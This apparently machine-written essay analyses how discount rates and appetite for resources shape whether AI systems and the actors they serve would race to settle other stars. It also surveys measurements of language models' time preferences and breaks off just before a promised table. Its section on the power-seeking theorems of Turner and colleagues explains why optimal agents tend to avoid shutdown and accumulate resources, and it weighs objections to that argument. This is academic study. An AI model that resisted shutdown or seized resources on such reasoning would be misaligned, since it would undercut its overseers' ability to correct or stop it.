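# Time preference and the race for cosmic resources among AI systems and the actors they empower

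## Patience, appetite for resources and unclaimed space

Time preference is the degree to which someone values a benefit less because it comes later. Economists use the idea to explain saving and borrowing, and philosophers argue over whether a society may care less about people who will live centuries from now. The idea also applies to resources in space. Our galaxy holds more than a hundred billion stars, and there are billions of other galaxies. Reaching these stars would take anywhere from a few years to billions of years. The more an actor discounts later benefits, the less it would give up today for a star it can use only after such a wait.

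Advanced AI makes the question more pressing because AI systems might design and run the probes that settle other stars, and some of these systems might pursue their own goals there. A probe is a self-replicating machine that settles a star system and can build more probes from what it finds. (The economist Robin Hanson, who modelled colonization as a race, calls it a seed.) Since one probe can become many, an actor with a modest budget could in principle start a very large expansion.

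### How discounting works

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an actor marks down a benefit because it comes later. The discount factor is the share of the value that remains. At a constant rate r, the factor for a benefit due in t years is 1/(1 + r)^t. For example, 1,000 units of some good due in 50 years are worth 228 units today to an actor with a 3% rate (a factor of 0.228), and 951 units to one with a 0.1% rate (a factor of 0.951).

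An actor may discount a later benefit for several reasons. It may expect to be richer by then, so that extra units will matter less. It may be able to invest an earlier benefit and earn a return. It may doubt that the later benefit will ever arrive. Pure time preference is the part of the discount rate that reflects only the delay itself, apart from these reasons. An actor is patient if its pure time preference is zero or close to it.

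The standard formula for the discount rate goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* gives it as r = δ + ηg, where δ is pure time preference, g is the expected growth rate, and η measures how quickly further consumption loses value as the actor grows richer. With δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the discount rate is 2.1%, nearly all of it due to growth. An observer who saw only the 2.1% could easily mistake a patient actor for an impatient one.

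Ramsey called a positive δ "ethically indefensible", but his private view may have differed. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage of his in which he pictures the world in perspective, with the stars "as small as three-penny bits", and gives the eventual cooling of the world a present value of almost nothing. They defend some preference for nearer wellbeing, partly because duties to particular people weaken over the generations. This dispute is about what a society ought to do, but forecasting what an actor will do requires the actor's actual δ.

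Risk can be counted in the discount rate or in the expected benefits. The economist Nicholas Stern, in his work on climate change, set δ at 0.1% a year solely to account for the chance of human extinction, while the philosopher Derek Parfit wanted to count such a chance directly in the expected benefits. For cosmic resources, it helps to separate pure time preference from the yearly chance of losing the benefit, for example to theft, war, taxation or a rival, and then add the two to get the effective discount rate. If a perfectly patient actor faces a 2% chance each year that someone seizes its claim, its 1,000 units due in 50 years are worth 364 today. That is much closer to the 228 for the actor that discounts at 3% than to the 951 for the one that discounts at 0.1%. Danger can make a patient actor behave like an impatient one, but the patient actor would take the long view again if the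 danger passed.

All these sums use a constant rate, which gives an exponential curve. A hyperbolic curve starts out just as steep and then flattens. The usual form is 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the initial steepness. The table gives the present value of 1,000 units on each curve, with r and k both at 3%.

| Delay in years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 971 | 971 |
| 10 | 744 | 769 |
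| 50 | 228 | 400 |
| 100 | 52 | 250 |
| 500 | 0.0004 | 63 |
| 1,000 | less than a billionth | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively nothing | 0.03 |

The two actors would be hard to tell apart if the prize were a decade away. If it were a thousand years away, one would place almost no value on it, while the other would still give it about 3% of its full value. Even at a constant rate of 0.1% a year, a prize a million years away is worth effectively nothing, so whether a pure time preference counts as "close to zero" depends on how far away the prize is.

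Hyperbolic discounting can reverse the actor's ranking of two prizes as they draw near. For example, if the actor must choose between one unit in year 100 and two units in year 150, it values them today at 0.25 and 0.36, so it prefers the later prize. In year 100 the values are 1 and 0.8, and it takes the single unit. An exponential actor at 3% prefers the single unit throughout. A hyperbolic actor might therefore plan a long voyage in good faith and cancel it just before departure, unless it found a way to bind itself.

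### Appetite is a separate matter

Patience concerns when a benefit comes, while appetite concerns how much value each further star adds. To a resource-hungry actor, each further star is worth about as much as the last, but a satiable actor soon gains almost nothing from more resources. If a satiable actor values n stars at n/(n + 1), for instance, the first star supplies half of the maximum possible value and the hundredth supplies about a ten-thousandth. In Ramsey's formula, a resource-hungry actor has an η of about zero, so growth gives it no reason to discount.

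Combining the two traits gives four kinds of actor. Suppose each could send a probe to a galaxy a billion light years away.

| Actor | Example | What it would want from the distant galaxy | Reason to race for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and resource-hungry | An AI system that aims at the largest possible number of paperclips, whenever they come | All of it, nearly as much as if it lay next door | Strong, since a galaxy lost to a rival is a full loss |
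| Patient and satiable | A community that wants to live safely for billions of years | At most a reserve, and closer stars would serve better | Weak |
| Impatient and resource-hungry | A firm that wants the greatest possible output this century | Almost nothing, because the output comes too late | None, though it wants everything within quick reach |
| Impatient and satiable | A person who wants a comfortable life | Nothing | None |

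Only an actor that is both patient and hungry for resources has an obvious reason to race. The essay *Rationalists don't care about the future* claims that an impatient agent, one that maximises expected utility with time discounting, need not even consider expanding beyond its own planet. This is right for other galaxies at any ordinary discount rate, but too strong for the nearest stars. At 3% a year, a benefit due in ten years keeps about three quarters of its value, and a fast probe could cover four light years in less time than that.

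Most people's wants for themselves run out quickly, but the hungry type, who would still care about a billionth star, may not be rare. *Convergence and Compromise* gives several reasons, in a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Others might want more galactic art installations than a rival has, and that want has no natural stopping point as long as the rival keeps building.

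Mixed motives matter more, because nearly everyone has them. Imagine an actor that gets ln(s) units of value, where ln is the natural logarithm, from spending s stars on itself, plus a constant one millionth of a unit from each star spent on some cause. It spends the first million stars on itself, since each of those is worth more to it there, and every later star on the cause. It therefore looks satiable when it has only a few stars, but is resource-hungry when a galaxy is available. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* makes a similar prediction about the period after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), when many groups might come to value resources linearly because they have already satisfied their other wants.

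Today's billionaires offer only thin evidence of what people would want with far greater wealth. Forethought puts their combined wealth at about $16 trillion, which at a 5% real return would yield $800 billion a year, and their giving at about $50 billion, or 6% of that return. Great wealth seems not to have led most of them to spend on large impersonal causes. But billionaires can still find things to buy, and we don't know what they would want if they were a million times richer.

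Neither trait implies good intentions. Forethought points out that patient values, which do not discount the future, can be selfish or rest on a misguided ideology.

### The physical setting

Nothing travels faster than light, so distance sets a minimum wait. Because space is expanding, some galaxies are too far away ever to reach. The accessible universe consists of the galaxies that a traveller could still reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls it the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. It contains fewer than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe, and about three galaxies become unreachable every year. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the same boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift is the stretching of light by cosmic expansion), so most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image are already beyond it.

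These are limits for light; a slower probe would reach fewer galaxies. They also assume the standard cosmological model, in which expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that they may not hold if a substantially different model replaces it. He also finds that a probe that travels more than half the radius can never come back, and no signal it sends from beyond that point can reach home. An actor that stays on Earth therefore can't gain resources for its own use from the outer galaxies, and has reason to want them only if it cares about what happens there.

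Nobody enforces ownership of these places. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies, yet Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) reports serious concern that the first nation to reach the Moon may be able to keep others from settling there. Enforcement between stars would be far harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response, and each might prefer to look after its own defences. Arriving first is an advantage where anyone may keep whatever they can seize and defend. Forethought proposes putting a supervising AI system on every probe to enforce property rights on the spot, so people could still change the lack of ownership before the first launch.

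Being first pays only if the first arrival can hold on. Conditions are defence-dominant when whoever holds a star system can keep it at far less cost than an attacker would pay. The best-developed argument for this concerns war between whole galaxies. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sets it out from an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Three weapons seem feasible under known physics:

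- Giant lasers give no warning. But a gunner in the Andromeda galaxy sees targets here as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that moves unpredictably will have gone.
- Projectiles near the speed of light can steer as they close in. At 90% of that speed, however, they give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and a slight push makes them miss.
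- Invasion ships have to brake, which makes them visible for thousands of years. They must also carry their own braking fuel and spend energy accelerating it, as the passage from Millidge in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains.

Wiblin concludes that whoever takes a galaxy first probably keeps it, and that a land grab of a few million years would permanently settle who owns what. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a very small literature and nobody can test it. It also requires the defender to be technologically mature and to have scattered its people and machines on shifting orbits. A civilisation clustered around fixed stars and planets is an easy target, and present-day humanity is an extreme case. An attacker that valued destruction for its own sake might not be deterred by its own losses. Most importantly, the defender's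 advantage comes from distance. Light from the Sun reaches Neptune in about four hours, so an attacker inside the Solar System would have nearly current information and short supply lines. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect defenders to have the advantage there.

### Who the actors might be

Some of the actors might be AI systems with their own goals, which their developers may not have intended. Such a system could fall in any row of the table of four actors, since an AI system isn't necessarily patient and doesn't necessarily have a large appetite for resources.

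Other AI systems would take their aims from the person or organisation they serve. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* suggests that friendly AI systems working for companies, police forces, militaries and governments may well never colonize space. The people in charge might oppose it, or it might fall outside the organisation's mandate. A highly capable and well-behaved system could then forgo space colonization for reasons unrelated to discounting.

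AI-empowered actors are the people, firms and states whose reach depends on AI systems acting for them. They may be more or less patient than the systems they use. A firm's founder may care about the next million years while its board cares about the next few quarters, and the AI system might follow either.

### The hypothesis

The claim under test is that patient actors race for the frontier while impatient actors fight over near resources. The frontier is the outer edge of settled space, beyond which resources are unclaimed. Near resources are the energy and matter of the Solar System, usable within years or decades. The reasoning is that a patient actor loses little by waiting for distant resources, while an impatient one finds only nearby resources worth contesting.

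There are reasons to doubt that patience leads actors to race for distant resources rather than fight over near ones. A patient actor needs near resources to build its first probes, so it may fight for them as hard as anyone. An impatient actor may do better by buying or sharing them than by fighting. And if distance protects the holder of a far galaxy but not the holder of an asteroid, actors might race far away and fight close to home however patient they are. A fair test therefore compares actors with the same appetite for resources, technology and exposure to loss, to see whether the one with the lower pure time preference puts more of its means into reaching the frontier and less into conflict over the Solar System.

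## What distant resources are worth to an actor that discounts

### A growing sphere of stars

Suppose an actor sends probes in every direction today, and each probe builds more when it arrives. The settled region is then a sphere whose radius grows at some speed v. After t years, its radius is vt and its surface area is 4πv²t². If each cubic light year contains ρ stars, the actor gains 4πρv³t² stars a year, so the yearly gain grows with the square of time.

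Let each star be worth one unit when a probe settles it, and let δ be the actor's pure time preference (or its effective discount rate, if it might lose the stars). A star that a probe settles in year t is then worth e^(−δt) today, which is the continuous version of the exponential curve. Adding up all future years gives the present value of the whole expansion:

∫ 4πρv³t²e^(−δt) dt = 8πρv³/δ³

The integral of t²e^(−δt) from zero to infinity is 2/δ³. The total is finite even though the sphere never stops growing, because the exponential eventually falls faster than t² rises. The total depends on the probes' speed and the discount rate only through the ratio v/δ, so either halving the discount rate or doubling the speed multiplies it by eight.

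Half of the value arrives within about 2.67/δ years. The table assumes 0.004 stars per cubic light year, roughly the density near the Sun. It also assumes that probes advance at 10% of the speed of light, the speed that *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* uses in a similar model.

| Discount rate per year | Half the value arrives within | Radius by then | Present value of all the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
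| 3% | 89 years | 9 light years | about 4 stars held today |
| 1% | 267 years | 27 light years | about 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,670 years | 267 light years | about 100,000 |

To an actor with a 1% discount rate, an endless universe of stars is worth about as much as 100 stars it could have immediately. If each star yields a steady yearly benefit instead of a single one, the total value varies with 1/δ⁴, so it falls even faster as the discount rate δ rises.

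Other galaxies matter only at far lower discount rates. At one in a million a year, half the value takes 2.7 million years to arrive, and light takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. If Andromeda holds a trillion stars and probes travel at almost the speed of light, the whole galaxy is worth about as much as 82 billion stars available today at a rate of one in a million, but only 14 at one in 100,000.

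The assumption of uniform density holds for the first few hundred light years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, but most of its disc is only around a thousand light years thick, so the settled region soon reaches the top and bottom and then spreads mainly sideways. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that anything spreading over a surface can grow at most with the square of time. The number of new stars each year then rises with t instead of t², and the discounted total varies with 1/δ² instead of 1/δ³. Beyond the rim, the probes find almost no new stars until they reach another galaxy. Over billions of years the expansion of space also slows the gain, which *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* does not model. The figures in the table are therefore reasonable, but 2.7 million years is only a guide to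 the timescale.

In that model, the yearly chance of an event that cancels the benefit serves as a discount rate. The model compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with spending $1 million on vitamin A supplements. On deliberately cautious assumptions, reducing extinction risk does more expected good only if that yearly chance is below about 0.0135%. At that rate, half the value of the sphere described above would arrive within 20,000 years, so even an argument that rests on the distant future may depend very little on other galaxies.

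### How the shape of the curve changes the result

On the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt), the stars that probes reach in year t are worth 4πρv³t²/(1 + kt) today. This value keeps rising with t and is close to 4πρv³t/k when t is large. Every century therefore adds more present value than the one before it, and in an endless universe the total is infinite. If the expansion must stop after some very long time, half the present value comes from stars reached in the last 29% of that time, compared with the last 21% for an actor that doesn't discount at all.

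The difference from the exponential curve is already large within our part of the galaxy. Under the table's assumptions, an actor with k at 3% values the first 10,000 years of expansion at about 83,000 present stars, while an exponential actor at 3% values them at about 4.

A slowly falling discount curve of the form 1/(1 + kt)^a makes the value of the sphere infinite when the exponent a is 3 or less and finite when it is more. One way to get such curves, considered in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013), is to average exponential discounters whose rates follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like curve with a long right tail). The shape of that distribution sets the exponent. Choices about the next few years provide little evidence about the exponent, which is a reason to be careful with the discount curves that researchers have measured in language models.

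An actor that discounts exponentially can give noticeable weight to the far future only if it barely discounts the near future (Jamison and Jamison 2010). If its rate is low enough for it to care about Andromeda, it discounts a benefit a century away by only about 0.01%. An exponential actor that is visibly impatient about next year therefore doesn't want the resources of other galaxies.

Uncertainty about the right rate can also make an actor give the far future more weight. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that an exponential discounter who is unsure of the rate should discount the very distant future at the lowest rate that might be correct. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) proves a similar result for hyperbolic discounters, who should use the harmonic mean of the possible rates. If 1% and 3% are equally likely, the harmonic mean is 1.5%. Uncertainty has a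 large effect on the value of the growing sphere, which is inversely proportional to the cube of the rate. An actor that is 99% sure its rate should be 3%, and gives a 1% chance to 0.1%, values the expansion at about 1,000 present stars, compared with 4 if it were certain of 3%.

Uncertainty about danger works the same way. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains that if an actor doesn't know its yearly chance of disaster, its effective discount rate falls over time towards the lowest chance it considers plausible. The rate falls because the longer the actor survives, the more likely it is that the danger was small all along. *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational* argues that a hyperbolic curve can be rational for an agent unsure of its own future discount rates.

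An actor that discounts hyperbolically may never carry out such an expansion, however, because its preference between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one can reverse as the sooner one approaches. It may cancel a launch to use the fuel at home, plan another for the following millennium, and then cancel that too. Each probe that does leave could face a similar choice at its destination, between using the star at once and building the next probe, so an expansion that looked enormously valuable at the start might stall after a few stops. The actor could prevent this by building probes that must keep going, and launching a probe that nobody can recall already commits the actor to some extent.

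### Does exponential discounting always beat expansion?

Phil Goetz argues in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a LessWrong post, that exponential discounting outweighs the gain from expanding through the galaxy. He treats the galaxy as a flat disc of 100 billion stars whose density falls steadily from the centre to zero at the rim. Settlement starts at the centre and spreads at the speed of light, so after t years the settlers hold roughly 120t² stars, all of which go on producing value. He sets the discount rate equal to the return on investment, which he takes to be 7% a year, enough to double money about every ten years. He concludes that the result holds however generous the other assumptions are, and that hardly anything beyond the near future matters.

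Goetz's general point is correct, but his main figure is wrong. He says 3.3% of the value arrives after the first ten years. A commenter on the post found that the first ten years supply 24,008 of the 720,667 units, so 3.3% is the share that arrives in those years and about 97% comes later. Goetz stood by his figure, but the commenter's calculation is right. Half the value arrives within 39 years and 99% within about 121. Even on Goetz's assumptions, then, the actor has good reason to want the stars within a hundred light years or so, but almost none to want the rest of the galaxy.

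Goetz lists four ways in which the future might still matter:

- Minds could gradually speed up, so that each calendar year brings more value than the last.
- The settlers could get steadily better at turning resources into value.
- Some loophole in physics could allow exponential expansion, perhaps into other universes or down to smaller scales. He credits this idea to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future.
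- Knowledge could go on raising the value of each star exponentially for ever.

He rejects the first two because both would soon reach a physical limit, after which each year would add a smaller fraction to what the settlers already had as they moved further out. The other two would work only if growth kept pace with the discount rate indefinitely, which seems physically unlikely. But one commenter asked how sure anyone could be that nothing travels faster than light. If exponential growth above the discount rate has even a 1% chance of being possible, that chance contributes infinite expected value. Shulman replied that such possibilities motivate him only to a limited extent, because his concern for distant people is bounded. He added that discounting by time is a poor way to represent a bounded concern. In the terms used here, he describes an actor that is satiable rather than impatient.

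Other commenters questioned the 7%, because even a patient investor would insist on that return while money could earn it elsewhere. If growth stopped, only an impatient investor would keep discounting at that rate. Goetz defended exponential discounting, arguing that other curves produce inconsistent plans. But a rate of zero is also consistent, and so is a curve tied to fixed calendar dates, since plans reverse only when the actor restarts the curve from the present. A designer could give an AI system such a fixed schedule, and it would keep to its plans whatever the curve's shape.

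### Whether a probe could repay its cost

Shulman estimated in a 2018 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that the first probes could earn back their cost even at current market interest rates. The Earth's surface receives 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, about a million times the energy a mission would need. The Sun's total output is 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, and collectors around a similar star could gather at least 10²⁵ times the energy needed for the trip over the star's lifetime of billions of years.

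Shulman compares these ratios with the loss from waiting. The table gives the share of value that remains at selected discount rates and delays. At 3%, Shulman multiplies by 0.97 for each year, so his figures are slightly lower than those from dividing by 1.03.

| Discount rate | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.048 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
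| 7% | 0.027 | 0.0007 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻³² |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 1 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

One year's output from a star like the Sun is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the energy of the mission. At a 7% discount rate, that output would justify the energy spent if it arrived within roughly 490 years, and at 10%, within 335. If the sender gained only a billionth of the output, the limits would fall to about 200 and 140 years. A probe travelling at 10% of the speed of light reaches a star ten light years away in a century, which is within all of these limits. At 1% of the speed of light, the trip takes a thousand years, and the mission is not worthwhile at 7% however much of the star's output the sender gains. Shulman likewise concludes that slow probes would need low discount rates.

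Goetz and Shulman can both be right about an actor with a 7% discount rate. Nearly all of the galaxy's value to that actor is nearby, but a probe takes so few resources compared with those of a star that the first few launches would still be worthwhile. An impatient actor might therefore begin expanding to reach the nearest stars, and the probes could continue to more distant places whose value it had ignored.

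Interest rates might be very different by then. Shulman suggests that a robotic economy in the Solar System could double its equipment within months. If it doubled every six months and local resources never ran out, an investor who waited 110 years for news from a star ten light years away would give up 220 doublings at home, more than any probe could return. Local resources would run out long before then, so the boom would be short, but while it lasted investors would have little reason to invest beyond the Solar System.

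The calculation also assumes that the sender captures the returns. Shulman says this would require property rights that hold over great distances and times, perhaps with extremely stable AI systems to maintain them. If the colonists became new trading partners for everyone at home, the sender would bear the whole cost but share the benefit. Each potential sender might then wait for another to pay. A large government could still find the project worthwhile, though, and rich individuals might pay to go themselves. Even a sender with secure rights against the colonists might have to allow for taxes or seizure at home.

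### Value far away and value sent home

Some actors care about what exists at a distant star, and others want something back from it. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) separates values that need contact, such as knowledge shared across a civilisation, from values that don't, such as the happiness or beauty of whatever is there. Settling beyond our supercluster of galaxies would add much less to the values that need contact, because the parts of such a civilisation eventually lose touch with one another. An actor that wants happy minds to exist gets what it wants once those minds start to live at the star, but an actor that wants scientific results also has to wait for the signal to reach it.

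The sphere calculation can include the extra wait. With probes at 10% of the speed of light, a star ten light years away takes 100 years to reach, and a signal takes another ten to come back. At a 1% discount rate, this lowers the total in the first table from 100 present stars to about 75. With probes close to the speed of light, the signal doubles the wait and cuts the total to an eighth. Information is the easiest thing to send, and Shulman's examples of it include research results, blueprints and entertainment.

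Material goods are worth much less to an impatient actor. If they return at the speed of the probe, the value of the 100 stars falls to that of about 13. Shulman suggests that patient people at home could receive a larger share of what the probes harvest through slow, efficient transport, at perhaps 0.1% of the speed of light. For the impatient actor, that would reduce the value of the 100 stars to about one ten-thousandth of a star, before any losses on the way. An actor with no time preference would lose nothing from the delay itself, so it could choose whichever method delivered the most.

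Less time passes on board a very fast ship than at home. Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, shows that interest on goods in transit should be calculated using time on the planets. A merchant could have bought a bond at home instead of sending a cargo, and the bond would have earned interest for all the time that passed there. For a round trip to a star ten light years away at 90% of the speed of light, 22 years pass at home and fewer than 10 on board. At 5% interest, the cargo must therefore bring in almost three times its cost, compared with 1.6 times if interest were calculated using time on the ship.

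### Minds that think faster

Krugman's rule determines the interest charge, but a traveller may still care how long the wait feels, and so may an AI system that thinks much faster than people. Goetz assumes that discounting runs on subjective time, the time a mind experiences. If a mind thinks a thousand times faster than we do and discounts by 1% for each subjective year, its δ becomes 10 per calendar year. Half the value of the growing sphere would then arrive within 98 days, and the total would be a billion times smaller than at 1% per calendar year. Light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, by which time a unit of value there would be worth less than 10⁻¹⁸. Material from the outer Solar System that took a year to arrive would keep only about 0.005% of its value.

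A thousandfold speed-up would raise an actor's rate of pure time preference from one in a million a year to one in a thousand, and the actor would lose almost all its interest in Andromeda. An actor whose rate is exactly zero would be unaffected.

It isn't clear why discounting should follow subjective time, though. Many reasons for discounting have nothing to do with how fast a mind works. Thinking faster doesn't by itself speed up a factory or make an asteroid strike more likely this year. A faster mind might invent things sooner and so raise the return on investment at home, but then the reason to discount would be that return, which need not rise a thousandfold. An AI system's goal might also refer directly to calendar time or to the total amount of something that ever exists. A system that wants the most paperclips by a certain date has no reason to want them less because it has more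 thoughts in the meantime. Subjective discounting seems most natural for a mind that wants pleasant experiences and finds waiting unpleasant, and many AI systems may be nothing like that.

Even where discounting does follow subjective time, it might make a mind more patient in practice. Sandberg and colleagues observe that a mind running as software could slow or stop its clock. If it stopped its clock while its probes travelled, a prize a million years away would seem to arrive at once. Shulman made the same point in reply to Goetz, though he said he wouldn't want to live that way. Fast travel could have a similar effect, and Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008) describes it as a way for people to lower their time preference by spending money on fuel.

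Sandberg and colleagues attach conditions to this. The mind must have nothing better to do in the meantime, and a civilisation that pauses must overcome its members' differing time preferences. It also needs protection while it sleeps, because the risk keeps accumulating with each calendar year. If the chance that someone destroys it or takes its property is one in a million each year, it has a 37% chance of waking after a million years with its property intact. If the yearly chance is one in a thousand, it has practically none.

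## The time preferences of AI systems and of those they serve

The calculations so far took the actor's discount rate as given. An AI system would get its rate, if it has a stable one, from its training, its instructions or the aims of whoever it works for.

### How training could set patience

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward at each step, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The training usually aims for the largest discounted return:

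G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. The first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight, so later rewards still count, but a reward a thousand steps away keeps only about 0.004% of its value.

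Discounting of this kind can discourage long preparations. Suppose a system can either collect one unit of reward per step from now on, or spend n steps gathering resources and then collect two units per step forever. Gathering first gives more total discounted reward only if γⁿ is more than one half, so the preparation can last at most 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and 692 at γ = 0.999. If the system maximises its average reward over unlimited time, which is how researchers treat the case γ = 1, gathering first is better however long it takes.

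How impatient γ = 0.99 makes a machine depends on how long each step lasts. This γ gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and more than three months for a program that places one order a day. With one-second steps, an effective horizon of a million years would need a γ that falls short of 1 by about three parts in 100 trillion. Nobody chooses γ with such spans in mind. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares theories of waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, notes that researchers mostly pick it for computational convenience.

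Training also doesn't fully determine what a system ends up wanting. Imagine a system that trains in one-hour episodes and earns reward for each widget it makes. It might come to want as many widgets as possible within the hour, or as many as possible ever. If nothing it does in the hour affects later production, both goals lead to the same behaviour, and training can't favour one over the other. The difference would appear only after release. The philosopher David Thorstad recounts a similar failure in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

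The link is weaker still for language models, which first learn from huge amounts of human text. A developer who then uses reinforcement learning can score a whole answer or a finished project at once, so nothing within it is discounted. Training could therefore leave a model with almost any attitude to the year 10,000, or with no attitude to it at all.

### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known mathematical results on this subject come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to test the claim that highly intelligent agents would seek power whatever their goals. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule of action that collects the largest discounted return. They define the power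 of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the best return an agent can get from s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the one reward the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay for ever has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

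Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options tends to have more power, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Here "tends to" means that if you shuffle the rewards of any reward function among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer. The result holds for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1, but only in environments that meet strict symmetry conditions, which are hard to satisfy.

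A further theorem covers many more environments, but only when the agent does not discount future rewards (γ = 1). Only where the agent ends up then matters, not what happens on the way, so most shuffles of the rewards lead it towards larger sets of final destinations. Shutdown is a single destination, so most shuffles make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to keep away from the ghosts, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

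At γ = 0, by contrast, the agent maximizes only the next reward. If the rewards of all states come from the same distribution, an action that leads to a state with many onward options is no more likely to be the best choice than one that leads to a dead end. This fits the idea that patience gives an agent more reason to acquire resources. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. This is the claim that would matter most for a race for cosmic resources.

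Thorstad raises three objections. First, avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Money helps with most people's goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too. Second, he argues that the danger would be easy to remove. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then we learn little about shutdown by counting states either. Third, an agent acts on the rewards it actually has. We can't infer which version of those rewards training will produce from the fact that most reshuffled versions would send the agent elsewhere.

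Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this last objection, noting that designers try to specify good rewards, that some reward functions are more likely than others, and that real systems are rarely optimal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the view that power serves most goals is partly true, but is likely to predict behaviour mainly where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

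Thorstad's bank example is somewhat less persuasive when applied to space, because an agent with firm scruples about theft might still take a star that belongs to nobody. It would do so only if it wanted something the star could supply, at a date it cared about, and the theorems don't establish whether it would want that.

### What language models choose

Several groups have tried to measure time preference directly by offering language models imaginary money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum of $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000 after two years, for instance, the model's discount factor for two years would be 0.5. They fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these factors. For OpenAI's GPT-4o,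 the hyperbolic curve followed the data closely and the exponential one did not. The hyperbolic fit improved with scale, though the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

Mazeika and colleagues go too far in inferring that larger models place considerable weight on future value. The long tail of a hyperbolic discount curve would matter enormously over millennia, but their experiment covers only five years, and over that period gentle hyperbolic and exponential curves are almost the same. If an exponential curve fits five years of data badly, the most likely reason is that the model discounts steeply.

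GPT-4o behaved very differently in another experiment. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model saw eight such choices and named the first at which it would take the later payment. The answers gave discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so telling a model to be future-oriented rather than present-oriented could shift its factor by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o discounted more when told to be future-oriented, and its answers scattered so widely that the researchers likened it to a random number generator. The smaller stakes, shorter delays and different question format may explain the contrast with *Utility Engineering*, but a settled preference should hold despite such changes.

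Later studies used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard psychological test with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Its score is k, the discount rate per day of delay in a hyperbolic curve, and a lower k means more patience. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They report that k was three to eight times lower for language models than for people. When they asked the models to reason step by step, the 4B model became less patient and a larger 8B model became more patient.

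In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave the questionnaire to seven recent models in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model answered it 30 times under each of five conditions, with the items shuffled. The table converts the scores from the two studies into the delay at which a reward loses half its value.

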